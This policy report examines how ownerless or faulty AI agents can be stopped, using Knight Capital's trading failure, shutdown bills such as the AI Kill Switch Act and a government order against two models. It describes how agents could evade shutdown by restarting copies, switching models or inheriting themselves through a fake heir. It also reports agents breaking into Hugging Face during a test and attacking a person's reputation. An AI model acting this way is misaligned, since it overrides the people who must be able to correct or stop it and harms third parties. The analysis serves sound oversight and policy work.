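The remedy is an imaginary Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few vote, the agent passes to a community-governed commons.

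Botao Amber Hu and the artist Fangting then used language models to help find attacks on their own proposal. A thief could bribe the registry to declare a living owner dead. Someone profiting from a dead owner's agent could block the death notice. Worst of all, an heir could gain from killing the owner. Requiring several independent witnesses and a waiting period would make fraud harder, but the agent could still hire people to pass identity checks for it, set up a fake human heir, and so inherit itself while appearing to follow every rule.

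These attacks are plausible, though nobody has observed any of them. A more basic problem is that the standard would be voluntary, so the agents most in need of an owner could ignore it. It also aims to give every agent an owner, even if nobody still needs the agent, and it leaves open whether an heir may refuse one. The paper proposes inheritance because it assumes that termination is impossible, which may not be true.

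### Who could stop one anyway

An agent with no off switch still has suppliers and customers, and many of them could refuse to deal with it.

| Who could act | What they could do | How the agent might continue | What other people could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's owner | Switch it off | Restart from a copy elsewhere | Any other programs on the machine |
| A model provider | Close the account the agent uses | Run a downloadable model on rented machines | Access, if they share the account |
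| X | Suspend the agent's account | Open another, or use another platform | The agent's posts, which may be evidence |
| An exchange | Stop listing its token | Trade through smart contracts | An easy way to sell the token |
| The issuer of a stablecoin (a token tied to a currency such as the dollar) | Freeze the agent's coins | Spend coins that have no issuer | Money the agent owes them |
| The people who run the blockchain | Agree to change its rules | Move to another blockchain | Confidence that the rules won't change again |

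Switching off the machine is the most direct way to stop an agent, but the machine's owner has to know which machine is running it. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong point out that people who rent out sealed computers can't see what they are hosting. Unless the network's job or payment records identify the machine, an owner might have to stop every sealed job they host, including one that processes a hospital's confidential records or runs another company's trading system.

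It is often easier to stop an agent by cutting off its access to a model. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) note in *Trustless Autonomy* that a provider can halt an agent instantly by banning its account. TEE_HEE's passwords were sealed, but it sent its requests to a model through OpenRouter, an outside service that could have refused them. To stop TEE_HEE, the model's developer might have had to block all requests from OpenRouter if it couldn't tell which were TEE_HEE's. Like some OpenClaw agents, TEE_HEE could have used a downloadable model instead, but it would then have needed to rent enough computing power to run one.

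Changing the blockchain itself is the last resort. In 2016, stopping one faulty program, The DAO, required a disputed change to the rules of the entire Ethereum network. Few communities would do that again to stop one nuisance agent.

An agent can keep running long after its income is cut off. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a running cost of about a dollar an hour for one efficient model. At that rate, the $114,072 in the Spore.fun agent's wallet would last 13 years with no new income, provided the holdings kept their value. If nine-tenths of the money were in a stablecoin and the issuer froze that part, the rest would last about 16 months. It therefore makes sense to freeze the money before switching off the machine, so that the agent has less to spend on a replacement.

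Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could survive such measures if its expected income covered its costs, it started new copies faster than others could shut them down, and it adapted when suppliers changed their rules. In April 2026 they knew of no agent that fully met these conditions. Most existing attempts relied on one source of income, usually a token like Spore.fun's.

The first two conditions also conflict. If an agent's work brings in $240 a day and each copy costs $24 a day to run, the income can support only ten copies, however quickly the agent can start them. Every shutdown also forces the agent to spend money on moving. If the copies share a wallet with their developer, the developer could leave all ten unable to pay their running costs by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets to be common at first because developers will want a share of the profits.

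Qu and colleagues reply that central control can make such agents rarer but can't prevent them all. They are probably right, since an agent needs only one willing host and one willing customer. But someone dealing with a particular agent doesn't need to prevent all the others. Tornado Cash is also a poor comparison, because its users pay for each transaction and it needs no AI model. An agent has to keep buying computing power. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, a commentary written after the Hugging Face break-in, identifies this need for computing power as the one limit on copying that is built into AI itself.

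The commentary opposes a complete ban on ownerless agents, arguing that this would push those doing honest work into crime. It favors giving every agent an identifier and freezing the assets of those that break the law. This would spare the customers of harmless agents, but a law-abiding agent that nobody needs would keep running.

### Rules the owner has to set first

Pressure on suppliers is slow and can hurt bystanders, so it is much better if the agent stops by itself. TEE_HEE's developers arranged something close to this. The sealed program was to print the account's passwords to a log seven days after launch, so that a human could take back control. The developers had to write this rule before launch because they could not change the program afterwards.

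Owners can also add an expiry date, an heir or any other rule only while they still hold the keys. Once only the sealed program has the keys and nobody can change its code, the owner has no more power over it than a stranger does. A court can order the owner to stop the agent, but the owner has no way to comply. A company can replace a departed sponsor because its administrators still control the directory, but a sealed agent has no administrator.

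Suppose Ana wants to hand over control of an agent that sells film subtitles. She first puts its money in a smart contract that pays for computing only for 90 days after her latest signature. After another 30 days without a signature, the contract sends the remaining money to her sister. If Ana signs on March 1 and dies on March 10, the payments stop on May 30 and her sister gets the money on June 29. Nobody has to prove that Ana is dead, so the contract doesn't rely on a registry that someone could bribe. If she was only in hospital, she can sign again when she gets home, and the agent will have lost a few weeks' business at most.

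Ana should write the same expiry date into the sealed program, because the agent might collect its earnings in a second wallet. The contract should limit whom the agent can pay, because otherwise the agent could buy ten years of computing in advance. Any agent it creates needs the same expiry date, or that successor would keep running after Ana's agent stops.

An owner can also set rules that keep an agent running. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) imagine agents that would start work when their owners die and carry out the owners' wishes indefinitely. People have drafted wills on the project's website and tested them in simulations, but the project has not activated any. Each agent would spend only the returns on its savings, so $100,000 earning 4% would provide $4,000 a year without reducing the savings. At a dollar an hour, that would pay for about 11 hours of work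 a day.

Relatives could end such an agent only in a way the dead person had agreed to, such as a joint decision by descendants or a court's ruling. If the will named only the descendants, a court would have no way to stop the agent, even if it was harming someone. Hu and Long compare this to the old legal problem of the "dead hand", which the law has tried to contain by limiting how long the dead can control property through a trust. An expiry date would similarly limit how long an agent can run, if its owner sets the date while still alive and in control.

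## Trading algorithms and the Knight Capital failure

In most uses of AI agents, the owner can choose whether to set limits in advance, but firms that trade shares by computer have less choice. American brokers have had to put automatic limits on their orders since 2011. Since 2018, European firms have had to be able to cancel their orders immediately and identify which algorithm sent each one.

The failure of Knight Capital, a large American broker, shows why regulators care about this. On August 1, 2012, code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Knight settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without admitting or denying these findings, which appear in the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

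### How an algorithm sends orders

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 100,000 shares in a supermarket chain. One huge order could push up the price, so the fund's broker gives the job to an algorithm. The algorithm splits this "parent" order into 500 "child" orders of 200 shares each, and decides when to send each one and to which exchange. When an exchange completes a child order, it sends back a confirmation. The algorithm then adds 200 to its count, and stops when the count reaches 100,000. A person chose the shares and the amount, but nobody approves the 500 child orders.

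The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats trading as algorithmic if a computer decides an order's timing, price, quantity or any other detail beyond where to send it. This is true even if a trader has to approve the order before it goes out. Software that only alerts a trader to an opportunity doesn't count.

The program that failed at Knight was an order router called SMARS, which handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares. It followed fixed rules, so it was much simpler than an AI agent.

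### Nine years of unused code

The router had once had a function called Power Peg. Knight had several chances to remove it or make it safe.

| Date | What happened | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using Power Peg | The code stayed on the servers, and the router could still call it |
| 2005 | Knight moved the function that counted completed shares | Nobody retested Power Peg, which could no longer tell when to stop |
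| From July 27, 2012 | Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers and reused the flag (an on/off setting) that had once started Power Peg | A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work |
| August 1, from 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" | Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 |
| August 1, when the market opened | The router processed customers' orders that had come in before the opening with the flag switched on | Seven servers ran the new code, but the eighth ran Power Peg |

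Power Peg processed 212 customer orders and kept sending child orders for each, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but didn't send that information to the router. This led to 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 per customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others, and would have to buy them back.

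The failure also affected other traders. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

### Removing the wrong code

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account collected trades from several sources. An API key shared by ten agents causes the same problem. Knight's monitoring screen didn't help much because it displayed no limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

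The technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The SEC doesn't explain why, but the new code had gone into use that morning, and undoing a recent change is a normal response to a sudden fault. Without the new code, those seven servers also ran Power Peg when an order arrived with the flag switched on. If orders were spread evenly across the eight servers, the share of flagged orders going to Power Peg rose from one in eight to 100%.

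Staff could have found the source by comparing the servers, since seven were behaving normally, or by reading the emails. Even without finding it, they could have stopped the unwanted orders by disconnecting the whole router. This would also have delayed customers' genuine orders, but the failure was costing Knight about $10 million a minute on average. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

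An automatic limit could have stopped the orders faster than any person. The account where the trades piled up had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped orders when the account exceeded it. If Knight's $6.65 billion of unwanted positions built up at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. Knight also had a limit on the prices of its orders, but it didn't apply to orders that customers had sent before the market opened, which included these 212. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded a limit on profits or losses.

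### Who, whether and why

Knight Capital was responsible for Power Peg, but the SEC's order doesn't name the programmers who wrote it or the person who decided to leave it in place. Nobody decided to start it in 2012. An ordinary customer order triggered it because the order's flag had a new meaning on seven servers and its old meaning on the eighth. A record of who launched what would have led investigators to a customer who had done nothing wrong.

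Knight had not needed Power Peg since 2003 and meant to delete it in 2012. But Power Peg was part of a router that Knight did need, so disconnecting the router also meant losing functions Knight used.

Power Peg could still run because its code was still on a server, a flag could start it, the server was connected to the exchanges, and no limit blocked its orders. Knight could have prevented the failure by deleting the code or choosing a new flag, and an enforced limit would have made the loss far smaller. In terms of the retirement procedure described earlier, Knight had stopped giving Power Peg work but had never checked what could still start it.

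### The American market access rule

Knight already had a legal duty to prevent this. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and most brokers had to comply from July 2011. According to the SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The broker is responsible because every order has to pass through it.

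The rule requires automatic controls that block orders above a set credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and duplicates. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply. *Market Access Rule*, a page by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, also cites a separate requirement under which people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms must register. Registration gives an investigator a better chance of finding an algorithm's human author.

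The SEC found that Knight had breached the rule's general duty to manage risk, partly because it had no adequate safeguards against activating code it no longer meant to use. The rule doesn't specifically require brokers to remove old software, but the finding means that a broker can violate it just by leaving unneeded code where it can reach the market.

Knight's record also shows the risk of relying on certificates. Its compliance staff listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't look for similar ones. Five months later, its chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but did not certify that it complied.

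The SEC announced that this was the first case it had brought under the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what it had lost on the trades, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Brokers must still follow the rule, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (September 2026), a paper on trading systems built on language models.

### The European kill function

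*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more explicit about stopping algorithms. It has applied since January 2018, and ESMA treated it as current law in a February 2026 briefing. Britain has kept its own version.

Article 12 requires a firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every exchange or other trading venue it uses. For every order it sends, the firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible. If a firm runs 30 algorithms and one goes wrong, this attribution lets it cancel only that algorithm's orders instead of having to cancel everything.

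This kill function can't undo completed trades, and Knight's problem was 4 million of them. Cancelling orders also doesn't stop an algorithm from sending more. The regulation therefore requires firms to set limits that block bad orders before they go out, and to be able to switch off their algorithms. ESMA expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, the check that Knight's router lacked. With that check, the pension fund's broker would block a 501st order for 200 shares even if the algorithm's own count was wrong.

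Traders can't override these blocks on their own. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must watch an algorithm as it runs, so the decision to stop it doesn't rest only with someone who wants it to continue. ESMA expects a firm that uses another company's algorithm to be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

Firms must also record each material change to their trading software, including who made it and who approved it. Such a record might have shown who moved Power Peg's counter in 2005. It probably wouldn't have revealed the missed server, because the technician would have recorded the installation as complete. Someone had to check the software on each server to find that mistake.

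Every year, a firm must assess its algorithms, its lines of responsibility and its compliance with the rules. The risk team writes a report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior managers approve it. This review is weaker than recertification by a sponsor because the regulation doesn't expressly require firms to check whether anyone still needs each algorithm.

The assessments seem to have led to better records, though. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed ten trading firms in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) and found that most kept complete inventories of their algorithms. Many inventories gave each algorithm's purpose, its owner and the people approved to operate it, although some left out the operators. Some firms had skipped parts of the assessment. Even a good inventory would have missed Power Peg if it listed only the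 algorithms in use.

### AI agents that trade

When an AI agent trades through a licensed firm, much of this already applies. ESMA notes that the European rules cover any computer algorithm that sets the details of an order, though they don't mention AI. In the US, the broker's limits have to cover each customer's orders, whether a person or an agent placed them. This may soon matter to many small investors. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a paper on compliance controls for trading agents, cites a help page from the broker Robinhood called "Trading with your agent".

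AI does add some problems. ESMA warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* points out that attackers can plant instructions in the information an agent relies on. It recommends having a separate program freeze new orders when something goes wrong, without consulting the language model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, also recommends monitoring that is independent of the agent.

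An agent's response to reaching a limit also matters. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* simulated a market in which many agents sold their shares automatically after a 3% loss. In 400 of 450 shocks, the price fell by more than half, because each wave of selling pushed more agents past their limits. The paper concludes that an agent that breaches a limit should halt and keep its shares. Outside trading, a travel agent's software that cancels every booking when someone presses the kill switch could also do more damage than the fault that prompted the shutdown.

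### Agents outside the markets

Most AI agents don't work in a setting like this.

| What helps in trading | What many AI agents have instead |
|---|---|
| A licensed firm stands between the algorithm and the market | MJ Rathbun needed only a GitHub account, and its operator stayed anonymous |
| A firm has a known list of trading venues | An agent may use any website that lets it in |
| A firm can cancel an order that is still waiting | An email takes effect as soon as it arrives |
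| Every order has a quantity, and usually a price, that software can check | A blog post, a bank transfer and a code change have no common measure |

The lack of a licensed firm is the most serious difference, because the other duties need someone to carry them out. A bank or a cloud company could do the broker's job for some agents, since it knows its customers and can refuse their requests. Lawmakers have also proposed shutdown duties for AI developers. But when an agent runs a downloaded model on a home computer, there may be no company that could see all of its actions.

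Cancelling orders would not have saved Knight, because its trades went through too fast. It needed limits that applied before each order was sent. Similar limits would work for some other agents. If a water company asks an agent to bill 212 customers, a program outside the agent could count the outgoing bills and block the 213th without any knowledge of the agent's reasoning. Setting a limit would be much harder for an agent with an open-ended job, such as MJ Rathbun's work on scientific software, because nobody can say in advance how many comments or blog posts are too many.

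Companies could also copy the duty to attribute each action. Giving each agent its own credential would largely fulfil that duty, at least inside one company. They could also authorise staff to disconnect a faulty system before anyone knows the cause, which is easy to arrange.

Knight also had a strong reason to prevent the failure even without a rule, because it stood to lose its own money. When an agent attacks a stranger's reputation or breaks into another company's servers, most of the harm falls on people other than its operator. The case for legal duties is therefore stronger for these agents than it was for Knight, though the duties would be harder to enforce.

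## Shutdown powers in AI law

American law requires brokers to put automatic limits on their orders, but no federal law requires an AI company to be able to switch off a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed one. They introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The version on Lieu's website, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated July 13, so the sponsors had a draft before anyone announced the break-in.

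### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to any company that runs such a system, offers it to others as an online service and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

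The revenue test could leave a large gap. If officials counted revenue model by model, a model released in January 2027 would have no revenue for 2026, so the bill wouldn't cover it until 2028. Its developer might have replaced it by then. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and could close the gap by counting the revenue from all of a company's models together.

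A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down completely. It would also need the ability to suspend a single account, or every account that shows a risky pattern of use. Suspending accounts by pattern is a policy-level control, since it can catch agents that nobody has identified individually.

Homeland Security could order a company to use these controls once a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing.

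| Covered incident | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down | None |
| The system does something unintended | At least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
| The system hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring or from a shutdown mechanism | None |
| Loss of control: the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend | None |

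The bill defines loss of control very broadly. It gives serious examples, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but the list isn't exhaustive. MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh could arguably count if the agent's operator was telling the truth about not ordering it.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The bill also describes graded steps: slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, shutting it down, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. However, the department would only have to consider including these steps in its rules.

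Suppose the department orders a shutdown at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027. The company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of its operation), tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then check that it has, for instance by inspecting the company's premises. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the department to reconsider, but asking doesn't suspend the order. The department has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington until April 30. The bill sets no date for an order to end.

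Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so ignoring an order would make little financial sense.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is slow for agents. If the bill had applied to OpenAI, and OpenAI's staff had treated the June 27 alert as a covered incident, their report would have been due on July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. The bill would also exempt non-public information in these reports from freedom-of-information requests, so someone harmed by an agent couldn't use one to find out what the company had told the government.

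At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, when unpassed bills lapse. Saxena's *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (2026) reports that he said on December 1 he would also release a bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. If the kill switch bill lapses, he will be well placed to try again in the new Congress, as the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls.

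### Four cases under the bill

The bill is about models, but most of the problems in earlier sections were about agents. How much the bill would help depends on where an agent gets its model and how much harm the agent does.

| Case | Does the bill reach it? | What could keep going |
|---|---|---|
| A model inside a developer's laboratory | Unclear | Possibly everything, if the company is running a test |
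| A customer's agent that calls a covered model | Yes, through the company that supplies the model | The agent's software, schedule and credentials |
| A downloaded copy of a model | Only if a covered company runs the copy | Copies on other people's machines |
| An orphaned agent doing modest harm | Hardly | The agent, until someone else stops it |

Broadband Breakfast doubts that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because it began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Both points are arguable under the bill's text. Offering a system to others is part of the definition of a covered company, but not of a covered system, so a company that sells one large model might also need to be able to stop another that it keeps to itself. The bill defines red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) as testing in a controlled environment, which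 hardly describes another company's servers. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that its agents were still taking a test. The message board that agents built in May is a clearer case, since it began during training.

An example of the second case would be a garden-tool shop whose agent answers suppliers' emails using a covered company's model. The shop itself earns far too little to be covered. If the agent caused a covered incident, the department could order the company to suspend the shop's account. The agent would lose its model at once, but it would still have its mailbox password, and the shop could connect it to a different company's model.

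A developer can't shut down a copy of its model on someone else's computer. The department would have to consider how companies distribute their models when it updates the definitions, but changing a definition wouldn't remove the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. A cloud company that earned $500 million a year from hosting the model would be covered and could stop the copies it runs.

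The orphaned agent belongs to a travel agency that has closed. It still sends former customers the wrong check-in times, and a few of them miss flights. The department would have no grounds for an order, because the damage comes to a few thousand dollars and the agent is doing what its operator intended, though it does it badly. If the agent uses a covered model, its supplier must be able to suspend the account, but the bill does not require the supplier to look for abandoned accounts or to act on a customer's complaint.

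The bill wouldn't establish who started this agent, whether it is still needed, or why it is still running. The preserved telemetry might show which account called the model, but the bill doesn't require companies to record who started an agent or on whose behalf it acts. It also doesn't require anyone to confirm that the agent is still needed. An investigator would learn little about why it is still running, because the model company doesn't control the agent's schedule, keys or prepaid hosting.

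### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Six weeks before Lieu introduced his bill, the US government forced two Anthropic models offline, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

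| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could have access, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence for Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifted the licence requirement for both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide |

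Access to Mythos 5 also returned, but only for approved organisations. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout.

The dispute began when Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

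Commerce relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls both uses novel. Commerce had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

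The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An organisation that doesn't know whom each of its agents acts for has the same problem, since it can't stop one group's agents without stopping everyone's. The Kill Switch Act's power to suspend a single account would avoid this problem only when the account identifies the right customer.

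An agent that used Fable 5 also lost its model that evening, but its operator could switch it to another. The episode shows that a company can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but it is little help in working out how to stop an agent permanently.

### Asking a judge first

When Commerce issued its order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic soon circulated a draft of such a law in Congress, and Politico published the draft on October 16.

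*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises a bill drafted by Anthropic. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the AI companies could pay, would test the models and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) explains that the department would then have to ask a judge to block the model.

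| | Commerce's June order | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A judge |
| What they must find | A threat to national security | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Could it stop a model that hasn't yet misbehaved? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is the model off while the company objects? | Yes | Yes | Not until the judge agrees |

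The June order probably would not have met either bill's requirements. Researchers had gotten a model to do something its safeguards should have blocked, and that isn't a covered incident. The Commerce Department would also have struggled to show a judge that a billion dollars of damage was imminent.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He also considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill on risk reports and independent evaluation that other members of Congress introduced on the same day as Lieu's. The word "imminent" is a particular problem because if a model gave someone instructions for a biological weapon, the attack might be a year away. By the time Commerce could prove it was imminent, blocking the model would achieve little. Anthropic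 promised to rewrite part of the draft after the criticism, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Requiring a judge's approval needn't be slow, since American courts can issue emergency orders within hours. Getting the evidence to support an order is harder. No official could have asked a judge to stop the agents inside Hugging Face, because nobody in government knew about them until the attack was over.

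### The EU AI Act

The heaviest duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, and to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. Being autonomous doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk. The furniture retailer's Late Delivery Helper would probably fall outside these rules, even though it read thousands of customer records every night.

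Suppose a hospital uses an agent to rank applicants for nursing jobs. The company that supplies it must build it to record events automatically (Article 12). The supplier and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). Article 14 requires a design that lets a person override the agent's rankings and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

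Under Article 26, the hospital must assign people with the training and authority to oversee the agent. If the hospital has reason to think that using the agent as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. So if a recruiter notices that the agent ranks every applicant over 50 near the bottom, the hospital can't keep using it while the supplier looks into the problem.

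This is closer to naming a sponsor than anything in the American bills. But if the recruiter leaves and the agent appears to work, the Act doesn't require anyone to decide whether the hospital still needs it. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. Tom's agent had been running without him for six months when the retailer's security team found it, so logs kept only for the minimum period would no longer have shown that he set it up.

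These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The hospital has another year before it must comply, but its staff could start now by writing down who may shut the system down.

### Guidance from Singapore and NIST

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to divide responsibility clearly among the people who build, deploy and use an agent, and to decide in advance which actions need a human's approval. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Tying an agent to a supervising agent risks leaving no one accountable unless the supervising agent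 is itself tied to a person.

The framework tells organisations to plan how they will take a malfunctioning agent offline. That would help the hospital with a biased agent, but it helps less with an agent that works properly and is no longer needed. Such an agent needs an expiry date or a sponsor who has to renew it.

NIST is at an earlier stage in its work on agent identity. In a concept paper, it proposes a project to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents, and asks how to tie an agent's actions back to a human's authorisation and how to issue and revoke the agent's keys. NIST's general risk framework for AI, from 2023, goes further on retirement, recommending that organisations keep an inventory of AI systems, have procedures for decommissioning them safely, and assign responsibility for deactivating those that don't work as intended. An organisation that did all of this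 could answer most of an investigator's questions. But the guidance is voluntary, and operators like the one behind MJ Rathbun are the least likely to follow it.

### Should governments be able to order a shutdown?

The case for such a power is that a company doesn't bear all the harm its models cause and may have good commercial reasons to keep them running. In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after confirming that its agents were misbehaving, and another company's servers were harmed as a result. For similar reasons, financial regulators already require trading firms to be able to stop their algorithms. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) uses the break-in to argue that Congress should act before a disaster.

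A duty to have a shutdown switch is easier to defend than a government power to use it, and most of the objections are to the power. OpenAI needed ten days to find and stop every copy of one model family. A rule requiring it to rehearse this beforehand would have been useful even if no official ever ordered a shutdown.

Shutting down a model could harm people who depend on it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of keeping businesses running after a shutdown. In June, customers of Fable 5 had no warning. If a pharmacy chain's agent uses a model to check prescriptions, an order that shuts the model down at 5:30 in the afternoon could hurt patients who had nothing to do with the original danger.

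The bill includes graded steps and a provision for moving work to an earlier version of a model. These would spare many users disruption, since an older model can usually do most of the same work. But the department only has to consider these measures, and an older model may have the same fault. Congress could improve the bill by requiring a tested fallback for hospitals and other critical services. The pharmacy should have one anyway, because a model can also become unavailable when a data centre fails or a supplier goes bankrupt.

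Critics also fear that a government would use the power against companies it dislikes. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warns that the bill would let officials shut down AI "on a whim". That is an overstatement, since the bill requires a covered incident, consultation with two other officials, a report to Congress and access to a court. But "a goal the developer didn't intend" could describe some behaviour of almost any model, so an official looking for a pretext could probably find one. The model would then stay off for days or weeks while the company contested the shutdown.

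The June order gives some grounds for this fear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. This is unproven, and Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks. But the suspicion was hard to dispel because Commerce sent its order privately and hadn't published its reasons.

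The same episode also supports passing a law. Without one, officials still forced a model offline, using export rules and with fewer safeguards than Lieu's bill has. A compromise would be to let the government order a 72-hour shutdown and require a judge's approval to extend it. Officials could then act quickly on incomplete evidence, and a company that had done nothing wrong would lose three days instead of 18. The bill would also need to limit its definition of loss of control to cases where the system could cause serious harm.

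Downloaded models are the hardest problem for any such law. Anthropic says Kimi K2.7 was among the models that could reproduce Fable 5's demonstration, and the Chinese company behind it lets people download its Kimi models. The order took Fable 5 away from everyone, including people who used it to fix software, but anyone with a copy of Kimi could keep using it. A shutdown power may also push careless operators towards downloaded models, much as Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities may push teams towards ordinary accounts.

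Lieu replies in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that advanced models with closed weights are already breaking into other companies. He is right that the agents in the July break-in ran on models that only OpenAI could supply, and a law doesn't need to reach every model to be worth having. Cloud companies could also cut off the downloaded copies they host. But as downloadable models improve, a shutdown power over a few large companies will cover less of the danger, and more will depend on whether the person running the agent can be found.
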